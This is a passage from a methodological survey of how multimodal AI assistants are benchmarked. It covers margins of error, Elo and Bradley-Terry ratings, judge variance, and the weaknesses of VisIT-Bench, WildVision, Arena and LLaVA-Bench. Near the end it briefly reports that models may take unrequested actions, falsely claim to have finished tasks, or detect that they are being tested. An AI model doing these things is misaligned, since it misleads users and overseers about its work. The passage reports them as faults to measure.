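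VC-IFEval, whose constraints depend on the image, has the same problem. Preference training by He and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by 8.8 points on VC-IFEval but by only 1.5 on MM-IFEval. The same procedure generated the training data and VC-IFEval, so a high score on that benchmark after such training is weak evidence of a general skill.

### Reporting constraints and content side by side

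Recent MM-IFEval results from Zeng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VISA*, show what an average can hide:

| Model | Output constraints | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.9 | 60.0 | 63.0 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 62.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B after constraint training | 65.7 | 46.0 | 60.8 |

Qwen3.5-9B and MiniCPM-V-4.5 look equal on average but differ by 16 points on perception. Training Qwen3.5-4B on Ding and colleagues' constraint examples left its average unchanged but lowered its perception score by nine points. With 100 perception questions, chance could explain some of that fall. But a version trained on examples from another simple pipeline also dropped to 46, so the training probably did harm perception.

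Separate columns are a clear improvement, but MM-IFEval measures constraints and perception on different questions. It's better to check both on the same answer, as VSysBench does, because two averages don't show how often a model gets everything right. In this invented example, two models each answer 100 requests:

| Result | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met, content right | 65 | 45 |
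| Constraints met, content wrong | 5 | 25 |
| Constraints broken, content right | 5 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 25 | 5 |

Both models meet the constraints on 70 requests and get the content right on 70, but D does both on 65 requests and E on only 45. A second attempt or a formatting program may fix many of the 25 answers where E gets the content right but breaks a constraint. Users are much less likely to notice the errors in E's other 25 answers, which look correct but misdescribe the picture.

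The report should distinguish the share of individual constraints met from the share of requests in which a model met every constraint. Both figures are useful, but a model that meets each constraint 90% of the time, independently, will meet all five in a request only 59% of the time. He and colleagues' description of constraint-following accuracy doesn't make entirely clear which figure they computed.

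Content needs its own judge prompt, containing only the image or caption, the facts that a good answer must include, and the answer to be judged. If the prompt also lists the format rules, a missing bullet point may lower the content mark, so the same fault counts twice. The judge should also not lower the mark for omitting details that the constraints leave no room for, such as the wallpaper in a three-sentence description of the desk.

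To measure how much the constraints reduce content quality, the designer can have each model answer the same requests without them and give both sets of answers to the same content judge. The designer can also run the constraint checks on the unconstrained answers to see how often a model meets a constraint without being asked. If 60 of a model's 100 unconstrained descriptions already contain no colour words, a score of 70 on that constraint is only 10 points higher than the model gets without the instruction.

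## Turning judgements into scores

A program that checks a word limit returns a pass or a fail, and the share of passes is already a score. Marks from 1 to 10 and choices between two answers take more work to summarize. LLaVA-Bench turns marks into a relative score, and VisIT-Bench turns choices into a win rate against the reference and an Elo rating. All three need a margin of error, here the distance on either side of the score that covers the true value in about 95% of samples.

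### Relative scores

LLaVA-Bench's relative score is the judge's total marks for the model as a percentage of its total marks for GPT-4's own answers:

$$\text{relative score} = 100 \times \frac{\sum_i m_i}{\sum_i g_i}$$

Here *mᵢ* is the mark for the model's answer to question *i*, and *gᵢ* is the mark for GPT-4's. If a model gets 6, 8 and 4 on three questions and GPT-4 gets 9, 8 and 8, the score is 18/25, or 72%.

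LLaVA scored 81.7% on complex reasoning and 67.3% overall. These scores are its marks as a percentage of the marks given to GPT-4's answers, not the share of questions it answered correctly. The scale doesn't start at zero, because the lowest mark is 1. If GPT-4's answers averaged 9, a model with the lowest mark on every question would score 11%, so OpenFlamingo's 19.1% is close to the bottom.

Liu and colleagues had LLaVA answer the questions three times, and its overall scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. When GPT-4 marked one fixed set of LLaVA's answers three times, the standard deviation was only 0.3. Most of the variation therefore came from LLaVA's answers, not the judge. But every run used the same 60 questions, so neither figure shows how much the score would change with 60 different ones. If scores on single questions have a standard deviation of 25 points, which seems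 plausible, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about six points.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of similar questions. People who say one assistant is better than another usually mean generalized accuracy, which has the wider margin of error.

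Small differences on LLaVA-Bench are therefore hard to interpret. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023) reported scores of 73.9 for a 33-billion-parameter LLaVA model and 74.2 for a 65-billion-parameter one in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruction-Tuned Large Multimodal Models*. They warned that comparisons on so small a test might not be statistically significant. Keeping five candidate continuations at a time during generation, instead of one, raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 70.1 to 73.5, close to the larger models' scores.

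### Win rates and their margins

Human voters preferred LlamaAdapter-v2's answer to the VisIT-Bench reference in 71 of 259 votes, a win rate of 27.4%. A model as good as the reference would get 50%, not 100%. If all the votes were independent, the margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.274 \times 0.726}{259}} \approx 0.054$$

or 5.4 points either way. LLaVA won 64 of 244 votes, or 26.2%. The difference between the two models is only 1.2 points, so these votes can't show which is better.

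The margins are much wider for a single instruction family. A model that wins five of ten comparisons has a win rate of 50%, give or take 31 points. Bitton and colleagues plotted GPT-4's verdicts by family and found that no model was best or worst in all of them. Chance alone would produce much of this pattern. Suppose model A has a true win rate of 20% in every family and model B has 15%. With nine items per family and independent results, B would still score higher than A in about 27% of families, or 16 of the 60 single-image families.

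Even the 5.4-point margin of error is too small, because with five votes per comparison, the 259 votes cover only about 52 requests. If LlamaAdapter-v2 misread one photograph, all five voters probably chose the reference. Their votes make the verdict on that photograph more reliable, but provide no evidence about how the model handles others.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for questions that come in related groups. The same method works for votes grouped by request:

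$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_{i \in c} (s_i - \bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of votes, *sᵢ* is 1 for a vote for the model and 0 otherwise, *s̄* is the overall win rate, and *c* runs over the requests. Suppose a model gets 5, 4, 1 and 0 of the five votes on four requests. Its win rate is 50%, so its votes on each request differ from the expected 2.5 by 2.5, 1.5, −1.5 and −2.5. The squares add up to 17, and the standard error is √17/20, or 0.21. Treating the 20 votes as independent would give 0.11. (Four requests are too few for a reliable estimate, but the arithmetic is the same for 400.)

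Miller found that clustering made the standard error 1.10 times as large on one reading test and 3.05 times as large on another, where many questions shared a passage. In VisIT-Bench, two randomly chosen voters agreed on 75% of the pairs of model answers, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between votes on the same pair. If votes on comparisons with the reference are similarly correlated, then with five votes per comparison the margins grow by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.73.

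| Model | Win rate | Votes | Margin if votes were independent | Margin adjusted for shared requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaAdapter-v2 | 27.4% | 259 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
| LLaVA | 26.2% | 244 | 5.5 | 9.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 15.0% | 214 | 4.8 | 8.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.7% | 299 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| InstructBLIP | 12.4% | 194 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| PandaGPT | 10.5% | 229 | 4.0 | 6.9 |

The adjustment can change a conclusion. LlamaAdapter-v2 leads mPLUG-Owl by 12.5 points. The margin of error on that difference is 7.2 points if the votes are independent, but about 12.5 after the adjustment, which makes the lead borderline.

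A designer who has the individual votes can use a bootstrap instead of a rough correction. A program draws requests at random from the original sample, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample had, keeping all the votes on each request together. It computes the win rate, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the win rates. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, resamples whole groups this way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does the same with questions that have several paraphrases. For LLaVA-Bench, the program should resample the 24 images, because the 60 questions share them.

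### Elo ratings

A win rate against the reference ignores every comparison between two models. Elo ratings, which come from chess, use all the comparisons and put the models and the reference on one scale. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the standard formula for the probability that A beats B:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*R_A* and *R_B* are the two ratings. In VisIT-Bench's human results, the reference is rated 1223, LLaVA 1085 and PandaGPT 786. The reference's expected win rate is 69% against LLaVA, which it leads by 138 points, and 93% against PandaGPT, which it leads by 437.

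The appendix to the VisIT-Bench paper prints the formula with the two ratings in the wrong order. As printed, it would give the reference a 31% chance of beating LLaVA, and better models would be expected to win less often. This is only a misprint, since the paper's percentages follow the correct formula.

Only differences between ratings within a ranking matter, so adding 100 points to every rating would change no prediction. LLaVA is 138 points from the reference in the ranking based on human votes and 287 points from it in the ranking based on GPT-4's verdicts. Its ratings in the two rankings, 1085 and 1095, therefore don't show that GPT-4 judged it slightly more favourably than the human voters did.

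A single rating can't capture everything about how a model does against each opponent. The table compares the reference's expected win rates with the share of votes it actually won:

| Opponent | Reference's lead in Elo | Expected win rate | Actual win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 138 | 69% | 74% |
| LlamaAdapter-v2 | 162 | 72% | 73% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 228 | 79% | 85% |
| InstructBLIP | 266 | 82% | 88% |
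| MiniGPT-4 | 330 | 87% | 85% |
| PandaGPT | 437 | 93% | 90% |

The ratings fit fairly well, and every gap is within the adjusted margins. In the table, LLaVA did slightly worse than LlamaAdapter-v2 against the reference but better against the other models, which is how it can have the higher Elo rating but the lower win rate. Its 24-point Elo lead amounts to an expected win rate of only 53% against LlamaAdapter-v2.

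### Match order and the Bradley-Terry model

The traditional way to calculate Elo ratings is to update them after each match:

$$R_A' = R_A + K(S_A - E_A)$$

*S_A* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *E_A* is the expected win rate before the match, and *K* sets the size of the update. Suppose A and B both start at 1000, with *K* = 32, and A wins two matches and then loses two. The first win takes A to 1016 and the second to 1031. A is now the favourite, so it loses more points for each defeat than it gained for each win, and it drops to 1012 and then 995. B finishes at 1005. If A had lost the first two matches and won the last two, A would have finished at 1005 and B at 995, although each model would still have won twice.

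Giving recent results more weight suits chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their current strength. A fixed language model doesn't improve between comparisons, so their order carries no information about its strength.

Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 matches between two models and reshuffled their order. The ratings were stable when the stronger model won at least 60% of its matches, but when it won 51%, a single order could easily put the wrong model on top, especially with a large *K*. Averaging over 100 or more orders made the ratings much steadier but didn't always make them right. In a simulation with three models, B had a 51% chance of beating C, but the averaged ratings put C ahead by 19 points with *K* = 1 and B ahead by 8 with *K* = 16. *Ranking Unraveled* (2024) also found that some models' ranks stayed unstable after many reshuffles.

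The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by using all the results at once. Every model *i* has a fixed strength *θᵢ*, and

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}$$

A program finds the strengths that make the whole set of results most likely. The calculation uses only the number of wins in each pairing, so the order of the matches doesn't matter. For the four matches above, A and B get equal strengths. If A wins 60 of 100 matches against B, the difference in strength is ln(60/40), or 0.405. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies strengths by 400/ln 10 to convert them to the Elo scale, where A's lead is 70 points. Ties count as half a win for each side. A small penalty on extreme strengths keeps a model that lost every match from getting a rating of minus infinity.

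In December 2023, LMSYS announced its voting site's switch from Elo to Bradley-Terry ratings in *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a few months after VisIT-Bench had adopted LMSYS's Elo code. The average ratings and rankings hardly changed, but the confidence intervals became more accurate. Some later benchmarks, such as the one in *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), report both Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings.

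Bradley-Terry still assumes a single number describes each model's strength. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 matches against B, B wins 60 of 100 against C, and A and C split their 100 evenly. The best fit gives A a 53% chance of beating B, B a 53% chance of beating C, and A a 57% chance of beating C, which matches none of the three results. Such results could occur if A were good at reading text, B at poems and C at counting. A designer can detect the poor fit by comparing expected and actual win rates for every pair, as the table above does for the reference.

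### Comparing models on the same requests

The margin of error on the difference between two models is usually smaller if both answered the same requests, because some requests are hard for both. Suppose the answers of models A and B are each judged against the reference answers on the same 500 requests. Both models win on 70 of the requests, only A wins on 60, only B wins on 40, and both lose on the other 330. A's win rate is 26% and B's is 22%.

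If two separate samples had produced these rates, the difference of 4 points would have a margin of error of 5.3 points. A paired analysis takes the difference between the models' scores on each request, which is 1, 0 or −1, and computes the standard error from those 500 values. This reduces the margin to 3.9 points, just below the 4-point difference, so the models can be separated. Miller calls this reduction "free" because it needs no extra data.

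The human votes in VisIT-Bench offer little chance to compare models on the same requests. Bitton and colleagues drew combinations of request and model pair at random, so LLaVA and LlamaAdapter-v2 were each compared with the reference on about 50 requests, but probably had only about five of those in common. Using the same 50 requests for both models would have required no more votes.

Even with pairing, a small benchmark can miss small differences in score. Miller estimates that detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 1,000 independent questions, under assumptions he considers reasonable. With the variation in the example above, a benchmark with 592 requests could detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time.

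Comparing many models also produces false alarms. GPT-4's September 2023 ranking has 14 models in its single-image section, which makes 91 pairs. If all 14 were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would yield four or five "significant" differences on average. *evalci* can correct for this with Holm's method, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/91, the next smallest below 0.05/90, and so on. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired approach to a single test of whether any of the models differ.

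### Error from the choice of judge

Resampling requests doesn't measure how much the score would change with another judge, and adding requests doesn't reduce that variation. Suppose the choice of 500 requests contributes a standard deviation of 2 points and the choice of judge contributes 3. The combined standard deviation is √(2² + 3²), or 3.6 points. Using 5,000 requests would reduce it only to 3.1, while averaging three judges over the original 500 would reduce it to 2.6.

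Judge error can be large. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that on a text-only safety test, differences among three judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, and disagreements between judges on particular items accounted for another 16.7%. *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance on a text chat benchmark to the judge.

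Messing also used matches from Chatbot Arena to simulate intervals based on one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, the 95% intervals contained the average verdict of three judges with five prompts only 78% of the time. This result concerns agreement with a panel, not with the truth, but it still shows that a very narrow interval around one judge's score can be misleading. VisIT-Bench's 31,735 comparisons all came from one judge, GPT-4.

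The error affects rankings less if a strict judge lowers every model's score equally than if only some judges give longer answers higher scores. In the second case, changing judges moves some models past others.

### Do people and GPT-4 rank the models alike?

Bitton and colleagues report that GPT-4's verdicts put the six models and the reference in exactly the same order as the human votes, a rank correlation of 1.0. Their table of 25 September 2023 doesn't quite support this:

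| System | Human Elo | Human rank | GPT-4 Elo | GPT-4 rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1223 | 1 | 1382 | 1 |
| LLaVA | 1085 | 2 | 1095 | 2 |
| LlamaAdapter-v2 | 1061 | 3 | 1066 | 4 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 995 | 4 | 1087 | 3 |
| InstructBLIP | 957 | 5 | 1000 | 5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 893 | 6 | 926 | 6 |
| PandaGPT | 786 | 7 | 775 | 7 |

LlamaAdapter-v2 and mPLUG-Owl have changed places. Each is one rank off, so the squared differences *d*² add up to 2, and

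$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.96$$

The 1.0 may come from an earlier version of the ranking, which changed as comparisons accumulated.

A correlation of 0.96 is still high, and random ordering would almost never produce it, but it depends partly on which systems are ranked. The same swap gives 0.94 without the reference and 0.90 without PandaGPT as well. Almost any sensible judge would put those two first and last, so including them raises the correlation. The scoring method also matters. When the six models are ranked by win rate against the reference instead of by Elo, the correlation between people and GPT-4 falls to 0.77.

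Agreement on widely spaced systems is weak evidence of agreement on close ones. Suppose a judge's rating for each model is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 30 points. If two models are truly 150 points apart, the judge will order them wrongly about once in 5,000 tries. If they are 20 points apart, it will do so nearly a third of the time. This judge could easily get a perfect rank correlation on seven systems spread over 900 points and still be of little use for choosing between the top two if they are close.

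Close contests are hard to settle with human votes too. Messing cites a finding that removing 0.003% of the human preferences on Chatbot Arena changed the top-ranked model. A designer who wants to use a judge for close comparisons should therefore collect human votes on many requests for a few pairs of similar models, then compare the win rates estimated from the judge and from the votes for each pair.

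### What a results table should report

A results table should let a reader see whether a difference is larger than its margin and whether it survives a change of judge. This one uses models A and B from the paired example, with invented results for a second judge and for people:

| Who judged | Requests | A's win rate | B's win rate | Difference, same requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 500 | 26.0 ± 3.8 | 22.0 ± 3.6 | 4.0 ± 3.9 |
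| Second judge | 500 | 31.4 ± 4.1 | 29.8 ± 4.0 | 1.6 ± 3.7 |
| People, majority of five | 100 | 28.0 ± 8.8 | 27.0 ± 8.7 | 1.0 ± 8.5 |

Together, the three rows suggest that the models are too close to separate, although the first row alone would suggest that A is better. The human row also serves as a check on the judges. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends such a check on a representative sample. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

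The notes under the table should give the number of separate images, the number of votes per request, the treatment of ties, and the exact version and prompt of each judge. They should also name the unit of resampling, because a reader can't tell from "± 3.8" whether the interval covers new requests or only repeated runs. Elo ratings should be reported with the fitting method, an interval and the list of models in the pool. For small instruction families, counts such as "5 of 10" are less misleading than percentages. Publishing the verdict on every request would let others pair the results with those of future models.

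## What a score says about a general assistant

A margin of error shows how much a score might change with new requests of the same kind. It doesn't show whether those requests resemble what people ask an assistant to do, or whether the winning answers are the ones that help them. A developer who concludes from a good VisIT-Bench score that a model is a good general assistant assumes both, and also assumes that a test from 2023 still works on today's models.

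### One turn and still images

Bitton and colleagues state the main limits of VisIT-Bench's scope. Every item has one request and one reply, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can accept a correction or remember a photograph from earlier in the conversation. It has no audio or video. They add in a footnote that they don't necessarily recommend using models for every task on their list.

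The lack of a second turn may matter less than it seems. *WildVision* (Lu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) collected 8,076 votes from people who had chatted with two models about an image. These chats averaged 1.34 rounds, so at most about a third of them can have included a second request. But these people had come to a website to compare models, and someone trying to fix a boiler has more reason to ask follow-up questions.

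The range of images is probably a bigger gap. VisIT-Bench has a few families on science and diagrams, but most of its requests are about everyday scenes. A good score on those doesn't show that a model can read a scientific image. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests that skill with 161 tasks and lets models run code and inspect the images with tools. On 6 November 2026, the leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 64%.

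Artificial Analysis ran every task three times, and Gemini got 103 of them right in all three runs. Models that solved a similar number of tasks at least once differed much more in how many they solved all three times. VisIT-Bench compares one answer from each model per request, so it can't measure this consistency.

Bitton and colleagues defend benchmarks in general by citing studies which found that progress on good test sets was real and carried over to other data. Much of that evidence concerns new examples of the same task, such as new photographs for ImageNet. It gives more reason to expect progress on gardening requests to carry over to other gardening requests than to microscope images.

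### Requests that leave things out

The jeep request specifies the object, the text on it and what to write. Someone holding up a phone might type only "song title for this?" Some VisIT-Bench requests also rely on the picture in this way, like the seed question about why "he" is waving. But a crowdworker who has to produce a clear test item has good reason to be explicit.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* measures how much a question's wording matters. Its benchmark, HAERAE-Vision, has 653 questions that people posted with images on nine Korean websites. In one, a person who has taken a hook off the ceiling asks how to remove "this", meaning the part left behind. GPT-5.1, with web search, rewrote every question to include the missing information, and three people checked the rewrites against the images. The rewritten ceiling question mentions the metal fitting left after the person took down a white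 ring-shaped hanger.

GPT-5-Mini judges each answer against a checklist of one to five points, scoring each point 1, 0.5 or 0. For a photograph of a device on a steering wheel, the answer has to identify a driver-monitoring camera and explain that it watches for drowsiness and distraction. An answer that identifies the camera but only partly explains its purpose scores 0.75. The final score is the average over all questions. A smaller pilot repeated the test with 100 English questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites.

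| Model | Korean, original | Korean, explicit | English, original | English, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 | 65.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 | 51.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 | 44.4 | 47.6 |

All four models scored higher with explicit questions than with the original ones, in both languages. The smallest model, GPT-5-Nano, gained the most in Korean, which cut GPT-5's lead over it from 27 points to 15. A benchmark with only explicit requests would therefore have missed nearly half of that lead. In the English pilot, however, the lead rose from 16 points to 18.

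Part of the difference between the languages comes from local knowledge. Models shown orange bags beside a rural road mistook them for safety markers or wasp traps, but Korean drivers know they are sandbags for snow. After the rewriting, missing cultural knowledge accounted for 19.0% of the remaining errors in Korean and 2.7% in English.

*What Users Leave Unsaid* concludes that much of the difficulty comes from vague wording instead of a lack of ability. This goes too far, because the rewritten questions include information the model would otherwise have to work out. GPT-5.1, which rewrote them, was told to add information from the image. It added the names of the video game and the quest to a question about "those 3 baby dragons", so the tested model no longer had to recognize either. Working out what "this" refers to is part of an assistant's job. Under either explanation, a test with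 explicit requests will overestimate how well a model handles the original ones.

The size of the effect on ordinary questions is less certain. The benchmark excludes questions that earlier models answered well in their original wording, which leaves more room for a rewrite to help. The average gain across all user questions is probably smaller.

Web search recovered part of the loss. It raised GPT-5's score on the original Korean questions from 48.0 to 55.6, two points below its score on the explicit questions without search. That gap is too small to show whether search or explicit wording helps more. But search could plausibly help less, because a question like "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for.

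The checks on the judge are encouraging but not very strict. GPT-5-Mini and three other models scored the same 250 answers, and the correlations between judges ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. The sample had equal numbers of answers from each part of the scale, which tends to raise correlations. Four people then rated how appropriate GPT-5-Mini's verdicts were, with a reported correlation of 0.82. Anchoring may have raised that figure too, because they reviewed verdicts instead of scoring the answers themselves. Most of the disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or leniency.

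Sometimes the best reply to a vague question is a clarifying question. A model gets no credit for asking one when its reply is scored against a checklist of facts or in a single comparison with a finished answer. *What Users Leave Unsaid* mentions a separate benchmark, ClearVQA, that tests whether models ask for clarification.

### WildVision and its votes

Using real requests doesn't guarantee that a judge will reward the answers users want. WildVision made it possible to check this, because one website supplied both the requests and the votes. A user uploaded an image, chatted with two anonymous models and chose the better one, a tie or "both bad". Over 102 days, users called both answers bad in 1,326 of 8,076 votes, or 16%. VisIT-Bench's voters had to pick a winner, so they couldn't reject both answers.

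To build an automatic benchmark, Lu and colleagues removed unsafe and duplicate images and drew a varied sample of 500 requests. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with Claude 3 Sonnet's, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the ranking from users' votes, higher than any other benchmark they compared.

The two published rankings have 21 models in common and give a slightly higher correlation, about 0.96. As with VisIT-Bench's seven systems, much of this comes from models that are far apart. Among the ten models that users ranked from fifth to fourteenth, the correlation is only about 0.70. These five moved by at least two places:

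| Model | Rank by users' votes | Rank by GPT-4o | Average answer length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro Vision | joint 5th | 9th | 66 |
| CogVLM | 9th | 12th | 63 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10th | 8th | 97 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 11th | 13th | 139 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 14th | 10th | 138 |

GPT-4o judged the two models with the shortest answers less favorably than users did, and judged LLaVA-NeXT-13B, which gives long answers, more favorably. This suggests a length bias. LLaVA-NeXT-7B doesn't fit this pattern, so length can't be the whole explanation.

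The users' votes are themselves an uncertain standard. Lu and colleagues had two experts judge 100 of the comparisons, who agreed with the users 72.5% of the time on average. GPT-4V agreed with users on about 78% of comparisons when it only had to pick the winner, but on 57% when "tie" and "both bad" were also options. It had particular trouble recognizing that both answers were bad.

WildVision's ranking reflects something that exam-style tests miss. On MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, CogVLM scored 32.1, while DeepSeek-VL, Idefics2 and Bunny scored between 36 and 39. Users nevertheless rated CogVLM above all three.

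A single rating can hide large differences between kinds of image. GPT-4V led Reka Flash by 25 Elo points overall and by 108 on entertainment images, but trailed it by 13 on images from expert fields. Reka Flash took part in only 513 comparisons, so the figures for each kind of image are rough. Even so, the expert-field figure would be more useful to a hospital than the overall lead.

### Public voting today

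Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena, also began taking image requests in June 2024. LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024) reports more than 17,000 votes in the first two weeks. By 13 March 2026, Arena (2026) had collected 694,202 votes on 102 models for its image ranking. The top four models had ratings of 1288, 1279, 1278 and 1274, with overlapping margins of error. The first model's 14-point lead over the fourth means an expected win rate of 52%, so the votes barely separated the best models. The ranking is still active, and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a new model in October.

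Votes have some clear advantages over a fixed test, because people keep bringing new requests in their own words and there are no reference answers to go out of date. Arena also argues that fixed benchmarks stop working once models detect that they are being tested, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company.

One criticism is that a developer can tune a model to please voters. In April 2025 the site stated that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick was customized for human preference, and promised to update its own policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). A user who chose a Llama model because of the experimental version's rank might have received a different version.

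Readers can also mistake popularity for ability in the same ranking. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results, warns that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences and shouldn't be compared across its separate rankings. Arena's users also aren't a cross-section of the public, as Chou and colleagues found for an earlier period.

Another concern is that Arena, which investors valued at 3.1 billion dollars in October 2026, sells detailed evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. This doesn't show that its rankings are biased, but it is a good reason for outside researchers to have access to the votes.

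Arena itself no longer ranks models by voter preference alone. IT之家 describes a new ranking based on whether models take actions nobody requested, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task. Voters can easily miss all three faults, because an answer that contains them may still look excellent.

### Preferred answers that are unsafe to act on

VisIT-Bench has instruction families for medical questions, chemical identification, hazards and the needs of disabled people. In these families, the answer that judges prefer may be the wrong one to follow. Suppose someone sends a photograph of a mole and asks whether it is harmless. One answer describes its colour and edges and concludes that it is benign. Another explains that a photograph isn't enough to tell and recommends seeing a doctor. Bitton and colleagues had people choose by accuracy, helpfulness and detail,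 and told GPT-4 to consider specificity, so the first answer could well win unless the voter or the caption writer knows what the mole is.

Correctness also depends on who is asking. *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) deals with requests for directions, which often call for several steps in order. It points out that a description can often be marked right or wrong, but the standard for an instruction changes with the situation. It therefore writes the distribution of the judgement *y* as *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) instead of *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the image and text and *c* is the context. For example, "The door is past the table, on the left" may be enough for a sighted visitor, but a blind visitor may also need the distance and a warning about a step along the way.

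Even a judge that noticed the step might not lower the score, unless its instructions mentioned the user's blindness.

Averages make dangerous mistakes hard to see. A win rate counts a bad diagnosis and a dull poem as one loss each. Detecting rare mistakes also requires large samples. If a model gives no dangerous answers to the eight or nine requests in a family, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be about 30%. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 requests with no dangerous answers, and someone qualified has to read every answer.

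General ability does not replace this check. *多模态大模型图像理解能力年度报告（2026）* (蒋, 鲁 and colleagues, 2026), an annual report led by the University of Hong Kong, tested 28 vision models on perception, reasoning, aesthetic judgement and safety. The report found that basic vision was mature overall, but it also found an imbalance between high performance and high safety.

In fairness to VisIT-Bench, Bitton and colleagues said only that they hoped it would help measure shortcomings and risks. A model that often misreads hazards in photographs isn't ready to advise on them, so a bad score can be a reason not to use it for such advice. Approving a model for that use takes more evidence than a good score.

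### References that models outgrow

Scores also lose meaning over time. On 25 September 2023, the best single-image model on VisIT-Bench, as judged by GPT-4, was LLaVA-Plus, which beat the reference in 35.1% of 134 comparisons. The reference was a natural target for models at that time, but GPT-4 wrote it from a caption. A current model that can see the image may give better answers, so its win rate could exceed 50%.

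Win rates above 50% are harder to interpret. Suppose that half of 600 requests have a short, definite answer, and that the reference and two new models all get these right. A judge who has to choose between a model and the reference will pick the model on about 150 of these 300. On the other 300, which are open-ended, model A beats the reference 80% of the time and model B 90%. Their overall win rates are 65% and 70%, so a ten-point difference on the open-ended requests becomes a five-point difference overall. Deleting the requests that GPT-4 failed makes this worse.

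A reference that is much too weak causes the same problem on every request. By the Elo formula, a model rated equal to the reference wins 50% of the time, and one rated 100 points higher wins 64%. If both models were rated 500 points higher, they would win 95% and 97%. With about 600 requests, that two-point difference is within its margin of error.

LLaVA-Bench's relative score can also exceed 100. *Harnessing PDF Data for Improving Japanese Large Multimodal Models* (2025) uses Japanese translations of the benchmark and explains that a score above 100% suggests a model outperforms GPT-4. More precisely, it means that a GPT-4 judge gave the model's answers higher marks than GPT-4's.

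Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists 121.88 as the best score on LLaVA-Bench (In-the-Wild), achieved by the method in *Self-Aug* (2025). The listing doesn't identify the judge or the reference. The score could come from a better model, a more generous judge or a weaker reference, so it shouldn't be compared with LLaVA's 67.3 from 2023.

### Judges that change

Researchers still use LLaVA-Bench's 60 questions, but they have replaced its original judge, text-only GPT-4, several times. *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (Dastmalchi, An and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4V and asks for separate marks for accuracy and detail. *Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (2026) uses GPT-4o with marks from 0 to 10. *Beyond Logits* (November 2026) uses GPT-5 and describes it as the most advanced model available, although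 Artificial Analysis was already testing GPT-6 models that month.

The choice of judge can affect a score more than the improvement under study. LLaVA-1.5 scored 6.79 for accuracy with Dastmalchi and colleagues' judge, but 5.45 with GPT-4o as the judge in *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (Xie, Hua and colleagues, 2026). That gap of 1.3 points is larger than any accuracy gain either paper reports for its own method on this benchmark, though the prompts and settings also differed, so the judge may not explain all of it.

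Keeping an old judge model makes new scores comparable with earlier ones for a while. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) still uses a GPT-4 version from June 2023 as the judge on two other image benchmarks. This works until OpenAI withdraws that version, and by then the judge may be weaker than the models it scores.

A judge with downloadable weights avoids the first problem. *VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for image generators, takes its main scores from Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. It also repeats the evaluation with a fixed open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, because access to the other two depends on their developers. The main conclusions stayed the same.

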